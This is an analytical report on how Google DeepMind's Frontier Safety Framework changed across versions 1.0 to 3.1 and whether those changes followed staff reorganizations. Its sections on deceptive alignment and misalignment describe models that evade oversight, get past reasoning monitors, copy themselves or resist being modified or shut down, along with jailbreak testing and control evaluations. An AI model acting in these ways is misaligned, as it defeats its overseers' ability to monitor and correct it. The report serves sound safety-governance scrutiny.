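# Google DeepMind's Safety Reorganizations and the Versions of Its Frontier Safety Framework, 2023 to 2026

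## The framework and the groups responsible for it

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory and makes the Gemini models. Google formed it in April 2023 by merging two research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain. Koray Kavukcuoglu has headed it since August 2026, when the company announced the change in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Since May 2024 the laboratory has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists the dangerous abilities it tests for in its most capable models and the steps it takes when it finds them. Over the same years Google moved its safety and responsibility staff between divisions several times, which raises the question of whether any changes to the framework followed from changes in the people or structure behind it.

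Other companies have similar policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve companies with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds that require new precautions, and all twelve describe safeguards for models in use. The policies began as voluntary commitments, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and follow one, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models asks signatories to define risk tiers. New laws, as well as changes in management, can therefore lead a company to revise its policy.

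### From test to release

The central term in Google's framework is the Critical Capability Level (CCL). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), the current edition, defines a CCL as a level of ability at which a model could, without added safeguards, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind sets each CCL by tracing the foreseeable ways a model might lead to such harm and identifying the minimum abilities it would need. CCLs cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine learning research and development (ML R&D), meaning AI that speeds up or automates the development of better AI. Since April 2026, a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), has covered harm that is significant but not severe.

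Google does not test continuously, so a model could reach a CCL between full assessments. The laboratory therefore sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL. A model that crosses this threshold may reach the CCL in the foreseeable future, so the laboratory must examine the model more closely and draw up a response plan.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning model released in August 2025, went through the whole sequence under version 2.0. The CBRN threshold then covered models that could significantly assist a low-resourced actor, substantially increasing that actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), a short public document published with the release, describes two kinds of internal test. The first used multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods and weapons-related science. A model that fails these is unlikely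 to be much use to an attacker, but passing shows only that it has some of the necessary knowledge. The second used open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, and specialists judged whether the answers were accurate, complete and actionable. Outside testers ran their own assessments, which also covered chemistry. The evaluators tested the model without the safeguards Google later added, because they wanted to find out what it could do rather than what it would refuse to do.

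Deep Think outscored the best earlier model on every multiple-choice benchmark, and its open-ended answers were often more detailed. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had enough technical knowledge in certain scenarios to reach the alert threshold. It did not decide whether the model had reached the critical capability level (CCL) itself and said this needed further study.

The laboratory still prepared safeguards. Measures in the model and the system around it blocked dangerous answers, a monitoring system looked for serious misuse, and staff could limit or close abusive accounts. Testers then attacked these safeguards with methods that included jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The laboratory put the results into a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence and open to assessment, that a model's risks have been reduced to an acceptable level.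 This safety case was internal, so outsiders know only its conclusion.

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can run it elsewhere and remove those safeguards. The framework therefore pairs each CCL with a level of security against theft, using a scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Version 2.0 called for level 2 at the CBRN threshold, which Google DeepMind judged it already met. In version 3.1, the recommended levels range from "2+", which adds defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, to level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of a team of Google's AI researchers.

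In the last step, an internal body called the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the evaluation data and made the release decision. Google released Deep Think with the question of the CCL still unresolved. The framework allows this, and it leaves much else to judgement. If a model crosses an alert threshold but still seems far from the CCL, Google DeepMind can respond by moving the threshold. In judging whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, reviewers may consider what competitors' public models can already do. They may also accept security below the recommended level if they find it adequate. Google DeepMind concedes in version 3.1 that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Because the framework allows so much discretion, it matters a great deal who makes these judgements and to whom they report.

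### Who drafts, who tests and who approves

Six groups come up repeatedly in accounts of this work. The "AGI" in two of their names stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most mental tasks.

| Group | Task | Place in the company | Known part in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety and Alignment team | Research on keeping very capable future AI under control and aligned with human aims | Google DeepMind | Works on the framework; builds and runs tests for dangerous abilities |
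| AI responsibility team | Tests models for CBRN and social risks; about 90 people | Google DeepMind until September 2026, then Global Affairs | Tests |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Reviews ethics and safety assessments of new models | Internal council of Google DeepMind | Made release decisions in 2025 |
| AGI Safety Council | Considers extreme risks from powerful future AI | Internal council of Google DeepMind | Version 2.0 lists it among the bodies that may approve a response plan |
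| Trust and Safety | Content rules, abuse and product safety | Central Google division | Its compliance council is on the same list |
| Global Affairs | Public policy and lobbying | Google division | None disclosed before the AI responsibility team joined it |

The best evidence of who drafts the framework comes from members of the AGI Safety and Alignment team, who wrote publicly in August 2024 that one wing of the team, called Frontier Safety, works on the framework and develops and runs dangerous-capability tests. Their statement is clear but old, and it leaves open who settles each version's final wording and who can overrule the drafters. Version 3.1 lists no authors.

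The evidence suggests that the AI responsibility team handled CBRN testing. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a 90-person group that tests models for these risks and studies how chatbots affect people. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that the team was transferred in early September and that staff worried about its independence. In the Deep Think model card, Google DeepMind attributes the CBRN tests only to internal evaluators and outside testers. The responsibility team probably did much of the internal testing, but this is an inference.

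Trust and Safety also tests AI. When Google moved some of its responsibility teams into that division in 2024, it wrote in *Building for our AI future* that it was investing more in AI testing there. It is unclear how much of this testing concerns the framework's severe risks rather than ordinary content problems such as hate speech or child safety.

Responsibility for approving releases is the hardest to establish, because Google has described it differently almost every time. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published that February, describes unnamed "executive reviewers" with expertise in responsible AI who make launch decisions and oversee the company's frameworks. Six months later, the Deep Think model card gave the release decision to the Responsibility and Safety Council. In February 2026, Google's *Progress Report* (2026) listed Google DeepMind's "Launch Review forum"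 as the body that approved model releases, and its account of governance there did not mention the council. Version 3.1 of the framework, published two months later, assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function". The published descriptions do not establish whether authority was transferred or whether these are different names for much the same people in the same meeting. The 2026 report also introduces an AGI Futures Council, in which senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board advise on long-term questions. It is separate from the similarly named AGI Safety Council.

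A researcher at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, made the same complaint in a review titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer thought the new version was an improvement overall but found its governance section thin, with nothing on who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google has not disclosed who approves revisions to the framework either. Version 3.1 leaves that to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies". This makes it much harder to connect reorganizations to revisions, because the text might not show whether authority over the framework had passed from one group to another.

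### Four versions and three standards of answer

Google DeepMind lists the versions and their dates on its website:

- Version 1.0, 17 May 2024, the original set of thresholds.
- Version 2.0, 4 February 2025, which added deceptive alignment, the danger that a model hides aims of its own.
- Version 3.0, 22 September 2025, which added harmful manipulation.
- Version 3.1, 17 April 2026, which added the TCLs and raised the recommended security for misuse risks.

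Version 3.1 was still the newest version on 23 September 2026, when Rijo (2026) described it in the trade press article *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

The revisions came between seven and nine months apart. One could apply three standards, which differ greatly in strictness, to decide whether any of them followed an identifiable change in who ran the laboratory's safety work or where that work sat in the company.

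The weakest evidence of a link is sequence, where a team moved or a leader changed and a revision came afterwards. The versions were so close together that any reorganization between late May 2023 and early April 2026 was followed by a new version within twelve months, whether or not the two were related. Google also now commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year, so some revisions would arrive on schedule under any management. Sequence is more useful for ruling out explanations. The change of head in August 2026 and the transfer of the AI responsibility team in September both came after version 3.1, so they cannot explain anything in the four versions.

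A better standard for linking a revision to a reorganization is that the revision came afterward and its text contains a trace of the change. For example, it might name a newly created council or add a risk that was the speciality of a newly arrived team. A trace makes a connection plausible and gives a reason to look for better evidence, but it can mislead. The GovAI reviewer noticed that version 3.1 refers to "Google" where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind". That could mean that responsibility had moved from the laboratory to the parent company, or that lawyers wanted the document to name the company that the new laws regulate.

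The strongest standard requires evidence that the shift led to the revision, from an internal document, a public statement by the company, or someone with direct knowledge. Google drafts the framework in private, so a connection could exist without such evidence, but outsiders would have no good grounds for asserting one.

Whichever standard a revision meets, its changes can weaken the framework, strengthen it or leave it equally strict. A change weakens the framework if it lets Google release a model with less testing, fewer safeguards or poorer security than before, or if it turns a requirement into an option. A change strengthens the framework if it does the opposite, as the step from security level 2 to 2+ does. Version 3.1 put misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, into the same chapter as ML R&D. Reorganizing the framework in this way is neutral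 unless it removes a requirement. One version can contain all three kinds of change, so each change has to be judged separately.

The wording of a revision can make it hard to tell whether the rules became stricter or looser. Google DeepMind (2025), announcing version 3.0, wrote that it had "sharpened" its CCL definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous treatment. A sharper definition may also be narrower, in which case fewer models would meet it and get the strictest safeguards. The difference matters because staff who objected to the 2026 transfer feared that their team would lose its independence and its ability to spot dangers in new models. If stricter rules followed a reorganization, that would link the company's structure to the framework's text, but it would not support their fear.

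## Framework texts: versions 1.0 and 2.0

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 in May 2024, but its staff had been working towards it since at least 2023. A reorganization in 2024 therefore cannot explain anything the laboratory had already settled in 2023.

### Work before May 2024

In a 2023 blueprint for testing models for extreme risks, Google DeepMind proposed that developers test a model throughout its development and let outside researchers and auditors test it too. The results would inform decisions about training, release and security. The framework later added thresholds to this basic idea.

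In September 2023, ahead of an international summit, the British technology secretary asked Google DeepMind how it handled safety in its most advanced models. In its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), dated 27 October, the laboratory said a "cross-functional team" was already exploring a framework to cover a model's whole life. One approach would sort models into risk categories, each with recommended safeguards. Staff would assign a category before training by comparing the planned model's expected performance with that of similar models, allowing a margin for error. During training, they would check that its performance did not far exceed the prediction. Anyone who wanted to relax the safeguards afterwards could submit the model to an expert committee, which would review test results and other evidence.

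This was only a sketch, but in one respect it was more cautious than version 1.0, which Google published seven months later. It would have applied safeguards to models in risky categories from the start and required the committee's agreement to loosen them. In version 1.0, heightened safeguards apply only after a model passes a warning test. Version 1.0 also lacked the guidelines the 2023 team wanted for matching test results to safeguards, and neither document explains the differences.

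The laboratory was by then developing tests in four areas: biosecurity, cybersecurity, persuasion and manipulation, and "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. All except persuasion and manipulation have a counterpart among the risk domains of version 1.0. Manipulation was added only in version 3.0, in September 2025, almost two years after Google DeepMind had described its work on tests for it. Its addition therefore need not be explained by a new team or manager.

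A paper on the dangerous-capability tests came out about two months before the framework. According to *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), the paper covered tests of autonomous agents, ways to measure how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, and predictions from expert forecasters. The Frontier Safety team produced the paper and also coordinated the drafting of the framework. A reorganization in early 2024 could still have affected the final text, but the early-warning approach and most of the risk domains predated it.

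### Version 1.0: thresholds without matching safeguards

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, released on 17 May 2024, set seven CCLs in four domains:

- **Autonomy:** a model that can acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware.
- **Biosecurity:** one CCL for significantly helping a non-expert develop known biological threats, and another for helping someone with a doctorate or more develop new ones.
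- **Cybersecurity:** one for fully automating opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organizations, and another for enabling an amateur to carry out severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure.
- **ML R&D:** one for significantly accelerating research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, and another for fully automating AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

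Google DeepMind aimed to test its models every time their "effective compute" grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Effective compute is a single measure of performance that combines model size, the amount of training data, computing power and algorithmic improvements. The company estimated that a sixfold increase corresponded to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. It planned to make the warning tests easy enough that a model would pass them at least one such interval before it reached a CCL. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* that the company would retest at these intervals, but in the framework the company wrote only that it was "aiming" to.

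The framework called for a response plan when a model passed the warning tests, and it offered two scales of safeguards for that plan. Security against theft ran from level 0, ordinary corporate controls, to level 4, at which staff generally could not reach the weights even with a colleague's approval. Safeguards on released models ran from level 0 to level 3. Level 2 required Google to show before release that its safeguards met a set robustness target, meant to keep incidents below a number fixed in advance. Level 3 required preventing anyone from using the dangerous ability at all, which Google DeepMind called an open research problem.

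Google DeepMind did not match either scale to the CCLs. The framework indicated that a model able to help amateurs make biological weapons would need some protection, but not how much. The firmest passage concerned a model that passed the tests before its safeguards were ready. Google DeepMind "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other steps to ensure that the model did not reach a CCL without adequate security and that no model at a CCL was deployed without adequate safeguards.

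Google DeepMind aimed to implement the framework by early 2025, well before it expected the risks to materialize. In February 2025, it reported that it had built the framework into its safety and governance processes for models such as Gemini 2.0.

The best-known criticism, *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), appeared within a day of publication. Stein-Perlman thought the planned tests were reasonable but objected that the framework contained no commitments and often used the word "aim" but never "commit". Because the safeguards did not depend on test results, the company could not have committed to them even if it had wanted to. Stein-Perlman also thought the thresholds were high, found no promise to publish results or announce that a model had crossed a threshold, and worried about dangers from models that a company uses only internally.

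A Google DeepMind employee answered point by point in the comments under Stein-Perlman's post. Other commenters call him Rohin, and he is almost certainly Rohin Shah, one of the framework's developers. He wrote that "deployment" meant external release unless otherwise stated, though some CCLs would require thought about internal use. He said the laboratory preferred to try the framework out before committing to it because the science was young, but was running tests anyway and had already included results in the Gemini 1.5 technical report. The framework began with deliberate misuse, he explained, because that seemed likely to appear before misaligned AI.

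The reply is a fair defence of starting with a trial, but it concedes the main point, that version 1.0 bound Google to very little. Stein-Perlman also reported hearsay that the safety team had better and more detailed plans, and hoped that senior managers were not weakening them. The 2023 sketch makes it more plausible that fuller plans existed, but does not show who left them out or why.

### Version 2.0: security levels and safety cases

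Version 2.0 came out on 4 February 2025. In Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), Tom Lue, the laboratory's general counsel and head of governance, said that tests and safeguards had to change because models were gaining new abilities from extra computation while in use, and agents that use tools and take on delegated tasks were about to arrive. If Lue is right, an interval based on training compute had become a less reliable guide to when a model needed testing. That may be why Google dropped the sixfold rule, although the company did not give this reason.

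Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) matched each misuse CCL to a level on the RAND security scale. It recommended level 2 for the CBRN and both cyber thresholds, level 3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI development, and level 4 for one that can fully automate it. Google DeepMind presented these levels as the minimum the whole industry should apply, and said its own security might often exceed them.

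Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) advertised "stronger security protocols", a description that fits the ML R&D thresholds but is harder to apply to the others. Three of the five misuse thresholds received a recommendation that looks lower than the first step above ordinary corporate controls in version 1.0, published nine months earlier. That step corresponded to roughly level 3 on RAND's scale. The levels may not match exactly, because version 1.0 relied on an interim RAND paper and version 2.0 on the final report. Version 1.0 also did not require any security level for any CCL.

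Google chose level 2 for CBRN because it judged that the poorly resourced actors covered by the threshold are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. This reasoning is not fully convincing, because a better-equipped thief could steal the weights and publish them, and the framework itself warns that a leak could be highly damaging. For cyberattacks, Google argued that the harm from theft is uncertain because defences may improve along with attacks, while tighter security would definitely hinder innovation.

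Version 2.0 set out a much clearer procedure for releasing a dangerous model. Staff develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case, which must account for the likelihood and severity of misuse. A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release, and staff keep updating it afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think later went through this procedure. Google DeepMind based it on the old deployment level 2 and extended it to every misuse CCL, whereas under version 1.0 the company could have chosen the looser level 1 for some of them.

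The new procedure also omits the old level 2's numerical goal for incidents and some monitoring of internal use. The approval requirement applies to "general availability", which Google defines as public release for production use without significant restrictions. A preview for selected customers would therefore not need an approved safety case, at least under this clause.

### The part on deceptive alignment

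Version 1.0 mentioned misaligned AI only as a subject for future work. Version 2.0 added an exploratory section on it with two CCLs, both for "instrumental reasoning", the ability to work out how to reach a goal. Google DeepMind used "deceptive alignment" broadly to mean the risk that an AI system purposefully undermines human control, and declined to say how likely this was.

A model reaches the first level when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the laboratory cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control. The proposed remedy is an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning for signs that it plans to do so. Helen King, then the laboratory's senior director of responsibility, told Semafor that this looked promising because reasoning models set out their steps, like a pupil explaining an answer in an exam.

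The second level begins when monitoring of this kind no longer works. Testers check this with "control evaluations", in which they attack the safeguards to see whether the monitor would catch a model's malicious behaviour. The safety case has to show that the risk is acceptable even if the model is trying to undermine its overseers. Google DeepMind had no remedy beyond further research for a model that reaches the second level.

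The new section partly replaced the Autonomy domain. Google explained in a footnote that it covered most of the advanced risk, and that misuse of an autonomous model needed no extra safeguards on release and only level 2 security. But the two thresholds measure different abilities. A model that could buy computing time and copy itself, but was poor at hiding its actions, would have reached the old CCL and might not reach the new one.

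### Where version 2.0 was stricter and where it was looser

The table below marks each change as stronger, weaker or neutral.

| Change in version 2.0 | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended security level for every misuse CCL | Stronger | Version 1.0 tied no level to any CCL |
| Safety case and approval before general release at every misuse CCL | Stronger | Version 1.0 left room for a less demanding option |
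| Approval required only for "general availability" | Weaker | The safeguards rule in version 1.0 covered all external deployment |
| "Regularly" replaces the sixfold and three-month test intervals | Weaker | Outsiders can no longer tell when a test is late |
| Tests for models that may show an exceptional jump in ability | Stronger | A fixed interval could miss them |
| The response plan "may" include a pause if safeguards are insufficient | Weaker | In version 1.0 Google said it would pause or take other steps with the same protective result |
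| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons added to biological ones | Stronger | More kinds of attack count |
| No separate CCL for experts developing new biological threats | Weaker | The new CCL covers only low-resourced actors and mass casualty events |
| Cyber autonomy CCL includes drastically cheaper attacks | Stronger | Full automation is no longer necessary |
| Cyber assistance CCL requires costs to fall about tenfold, but is no longer limited to amateurs | Neutral | Narrower in one way and wider in another |
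| First ML R&D CCL gives doubled AI progress as its example, instead of tripled algorithmic progress | Neutral | The measures differ, so neither is clearly easier to reach |
| Second ML R&D CCL requires automation at a competitive cost, not a fraction of human cost | Stronger | A model would reach it sooner |
| Autonomy CCL removed | Weaker | The deceptive alignment part covers only some of the same models |
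| Two deceptive alignment CCLs added | Stronger | Version 1.0 had no thresholds for this risk |
| Named councils approve response plans, and one reviews implementation | Stronger | Version 1.0 named no responsible body |
| Aim to tell governments about a serious unmitigated risk | Stronger | Version 1.0 said only that Google was exploring such policies |
| Google's adoption of the protocols may depend on other developers | Weaker | Version 1.0 contained no such condition |

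Most of the major additions had been on Google's May 2024 list of future work, which included misaligned AI, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, and a scheme matching CCLs to safeguards. Four of the five people credited with developing version 2.0 had also developed version 1.0. These additions therefore look like the same group finishing work it had already announced, and a reorganization is not needed to explain them. The looser wording on pauses, the loss of the test intervals and the condition about other developers were not on the list, and the texts do not show who decided on them.

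The councils named in the framework texts are the only visible sign of organizational structure. The Responsibility and Safety Council had already been meeting for more than five years by October 2023. Version 2.0 put the AGI Safety Council in charge of reviewing implementation. That council would be better evidence of a link between a revision and a reorganization, but the framework does not specify when Google created it.

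### The condition about other developers

The most consequential of the looser clauses is probably in the introduction, where Google DeepMind writes that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Milder forms of this condition appear elsewhere. Google DeepMind says that the industry as a whole must adopt level 4 security for a model that automates AI research. It also says it may adjust the recommended security levels if a model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of other widely available models that have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks, or if the benefits of releasing the model's weights openly outweigh the risks.

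The argument for this clause is that safety is a collective-action problem. If one company guards its weights at great expense and a rival with an equally capable model does not, thieves will go to the rival and the public gains little. Google DeepMind concluded that developers should raise their security together. This argument supports seeking common standards more strongly than it supports making one's own precautions conditional. While one model leads, thieves can't get an equally capable one elsewhere, so protecting it may do a lot of good. The clause also doesn't specify how many competitors must fall short, or by how much, before Google may do less.

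Other critics of version 2.0 mostly wrote about the industry as a whole. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, examined Google's February 2025 framework along with four others. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that the companies' plans fall below the basic standards of risk assessment in mature fields, even though those fields deal with smaller catastrophes and with systems that cannot actively subvert their own assessment. Version 2.0's deceptive alignment section partly addresses the problem of subversion, because its safety cases assume a hostile model, but it offers no remedy for the second level, where the problem becomes hard.

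A broader comparison suggests that such gaps were normal. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best, Anthropic's, scored 34%, and the median was 18%. Semafor's reporter was more sympathetic to Google and thought that a constantly evolving framework made sense because AI was changing too fast for fixed rules. That is a reasonable defence of frequent revision, but it does not explain removing a test interval without replacing it.

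### The AI Principles change of the same day

Google changed its AI Principles, the company-wide rules on what it will use AI for, on the day it released version 2.0. It announced both in one blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*. James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who then headed Google DeepMind, wrote the post, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025).

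Google had adopted the principles in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven. Under that contract, according to Quartz, Google supplied the Pentagon with AI to analyse drone footage. The old text listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google DeepMind had repeated the list in its October 2023 statement and said that the principles guided which projects it would take on.

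The 2025 principles dropped these pledges. Google instead promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also said it would assess whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweighed the risks. The old rules had applied a similar test to technologies that might cause overall harm, but had ruled out weapons and certain kinds of surveillance whatever the benefits. Manyika and Hassabis justified the update by citing the spread of AI since 2018 and a global competition for AI leadership, which they argued democracies should lead.

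Google DeepMind writes in version 2.0 that the framework is meant to allow deployment "consistent with our AI Principles" but does not mention the change to those principles. Its own announcement that day also cites the principles without mentioning that they were new. The joint blog post describes the two updates one after the other and does not present either as a reason for the other.

The framework and the weapons pledge also differ in scope. The framework defines misuse as harm by "threat actors" who exploit a released or stolen model, so an armed force using Gemini under contract would ordinarily fall outside that definition, with or without the pledge. Removing the pledge did not alter any CCL. The stronger connection is that Hassabis and Manyika took part in both decisions. Version 2.0 lists Hassabis among those who led its development and Manyika among its contributors. Both had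 also been involved in version 1.0, so this overlap is not evidence of a change in leadership.

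## Framework texts: versions 3.0 and 3.1

When Google DeepMind published version 3.0 on 22 September 2025, it removed the clause under which its adoption of the protocols might depend on other developers, which made the framework stronger on this point. It still argued that such measures protect society only if the whole industry adopts them, but it no longer gave this as a possible reason not to adopt them itself. The document mentions competitors again later, in the rules for deciding whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

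Several of version 3.0's main additions had again been on Google DeepMind's list of future work. The February 2025 list included further risk domains, more precise CCLs and a broader response to ML R&D risks, and version 3.0 added material on all three. The list also included a way to handle models whose reasoning a monitor can no longer check. Version 3.0 did not provide one, and version 3.1 removed the threshold for such models.

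### A threshold for harmful manipulation

The new CCL covers a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, where severe harm can reasonably be expected to result. A tester would have to show that talking with the model changes both what people believe and how they act, that the effect is large and repeatable, and that it occurs where changed behaviour could do great damage. Google DeepMind does not say which contexts it means. The baseline is a world without generative AI, so a model could reach the CCL without being more persuasive than existing chatbots.

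The manipulation CCL is a misuse threshold, covering people who use a persuasive model to harm others. It would not ordinarily cover a chatbot that manipulated its users without anyone intending it. Google recommended security level 2, reasoning that harm from manipulation builds up slowly and that society has other defences against it. It called the CCL exploratory but still applied its usual rules on safety cases and release. The addition strengthens the framework, since no earlier version had a threshold for manipulation.

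### What the "sharpened" definitions changed

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) does not specify which CCL definitions the laboratory sharpened, or how. The old and new wording show that some definitions narrowed, others widened, and a few did both.

| CCL | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Helps low-resourced actors with scientific protocols, substantially increasing their ability to cause a mass casualty event | Helps low- to medium-resourced actors in "reference scenarios", adding expected harm at severe scale | Neutral: more actors count, but testers must also estimate harm |
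| Cyber autonomy | Drastically cuts the cost of attacks on poorly defended organizations | Removed | Weaker |
| Cyber uplift | Cuts the cost of high-impact attacks about tenfold, compared with using 2024 AI | Helps enough with such attacks to add expected harm at severe scale, compared with using no generative AI | Neutral: the new baseline makes the CCL easier to reach, but the figure is gone |
| ML R&D acceleration | Can speed up AI progress substantially, or has done so, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Has already sped up AI progress substantially | Weaker |
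| ML R&D automation | Can automate the whole research pipeline at a competitive cost | Can automate the work of "any team" of Google's AI researchers at a comparable cost | Neutral: the meaning of "any" is unclear |

Version 3.0 builds expected harm into the definitions of the misuse CCLs. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind called its CCLs conservative and said it was unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm, a remark that version 3.0 omits. The new definitions should reduce false alarms from models that do well on tests but would not help an attacker much. However, they require testers to estimate how many people would try to misuse a model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Outsiders will find the result hard to check because the framework neither describes the reference scenarios nor defines "severe".

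The clearest narrowing is in the first ML R&D threshold. Under version 2.0, a model that could double the pace of AI progress would have reached the CCL even if nobody had yet used it that way, whereas version 3.0 requires the acceleration to have happened. The change has a practical justification, because Google can probably measure its own past progress better than it can predict what a new model will do for its researchers, but the new threshold gives less warning.

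The second ML R&D threshold could be easier or harder to reach than before. If "any team" means every team a tester might choose, the new CCL is roughly as demanding as automating the whole pipeline. If one team is enough, a model would reach it much sooner.

### Misalignment and use inside Google

Flynn and colleagues also wrote that they had expanded the framework to cover misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. This is true of the ML R&D chapter, but the chapter on misalignment became weaker. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said it believed automated monitoring of a model's reasoning was an effective safeguard at the first instrumental reasoning level. In version 3.0, it called monitoring "one possible mitigation". It also dropped the passage asking developers to write safety cases that assume a hostile model, along with the control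 evaluations to test those cases.

Google DeepMind called the remaining section "illustrative only" and attached no rules for accepting the risk. Two months later, its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed four risk domains and mentioned misalignment separately, as an exploratory approach. Version 3.0 applied the word "exploratory" to both manipulation and misalignment, but a model at the manipulation CCL needed an approved safety case before external release, while the framework required nothing of a model at either misalignment level.

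Version 2.0 treated ML R&D as a misuse domain, where the main worry was that someone might steal or exploit a model that speeds up AI research. Version 3.0 gave ML R&D a separate chapter and added the danger that such a model might act against its developers while helping to build its successors. Because a company can run that risk without releasing a model, Google extended its safety case reviews to "large scale internal deployments" of models that reach an ML R&D CCL. This is one of the most important ways version 3.0 strengthened the framework, and it partly answers Stein-Perlman's 2024 complaint about models that a company uses only internally. The extension does not apply to the misuse CCLs, so a model that could help someone make a weapon needs no safety case for use by Google's own staff.

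The extension does not fit well with the new acceleration threshold. A governance body must approve the safety case before large-scale internal use, but a model reaches the acceleration CCL only once its use has sped up research. Under a literal reading, the review might become due only after deployment had begun. Alert thresholds reduce this problem because Google can base them on its own research progress and prepare a safety case early.

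### When Google accepts a risk

Version 2.0 required a governance body to find a safety case adequate but barely explained what "adequate" meant. Version 3.0 summarizes the grounds for accepting a risk. If a model has reached no CCL, Google treats its severe risks as acceptable, because the model should lack the abilities to contribute much to severe harm. The wording of the CCLs therefore matters more, since narrowing any of them increases the number of models that pass at this first step.

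When a model has reached a misuse CCL, Google considers whether safeguards have reduced the risk of a release to an acceptable level. It also considers whether the weights are secure enough, either because they have the recommended protection or because Google judges their existing protection adequate. Models at an ML R&D CCL face similar conditions, and reviewers may also consider a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave rather than what it can do. Spelling out the conditions is neutral in itself, because it gives reviewers a list of considerations without limiting how much risk they may accept.

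The weaker part is the allowance for competitors' models. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if another company's public model is similarly capable and has few safeguards. Version 2.0 made a comparable allowance only for security against theft, and only where the other models had not demonstrably contributed to severe harm. Version 3.0 extended the allowance to safeguards on released models and removed that condition.

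The reasoning is sound for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an attacker can easily use an equivalent one. But if every developer follows it, the first company to release a poorly protected model lowers the standard for all the others. A second dangerous model may also add risk, for example if it is cheaper or reaches more people.

Version 3.0 required approval before any external deployment, which closed the gap that had allowed previews for selected customers without review.

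It also removed the statement that Google might pause deployment or development if it lacked adequate safeguards. This weakens the framework, but less than it first appears, because release still required approval and the security condition applies to further development as well as release. A model with inadequate security should therefore still not be developed further or released, but Google no longer describes a pause as a possible response.

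Version 3.0 also weakened the approval rules. It replaced the named councils with "the appropriate governance function" and did not require anyone to approve a response plan after a model crossed an alert threshold.

### Version 3.1: Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 includes a log of six changes. The first is the introduction of TCLs for CBRN risks. The log uses the plural, but as Rijo noticed, the document defines only one CBRN TCL.

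The CBRN CCL kept its wording from version 3.0. It covers a model that helps people with low to medium resources in the reference scenarios, "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". The TCL concerns the same people and scenarios, but its standard is a "material risk" of attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm".

To show that a model had reached the CCL, a tester would need to estimate how far such people could get without generative AI and how much further they could get with the model. The tester would then convert the difference into added harm and judge whether that harm was severe. The TCL would require the same comparison, but a smaller attack would count if its risk was material.

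A model that reaches the TCL needs safeguards, an assessment of the remaining risk and approval before release. At this level, Google DeepMind does not require a safety case or recommend a particular security level, and it sets alert thresholds only for CCLs. This is still stricter than version 3.0, which treated the severe risks of every model below a CCL as acceptable and did not require further assessment of lesser risks. Cyberattacks and manipulation have no TCL, though Google says it may add more TCLs.

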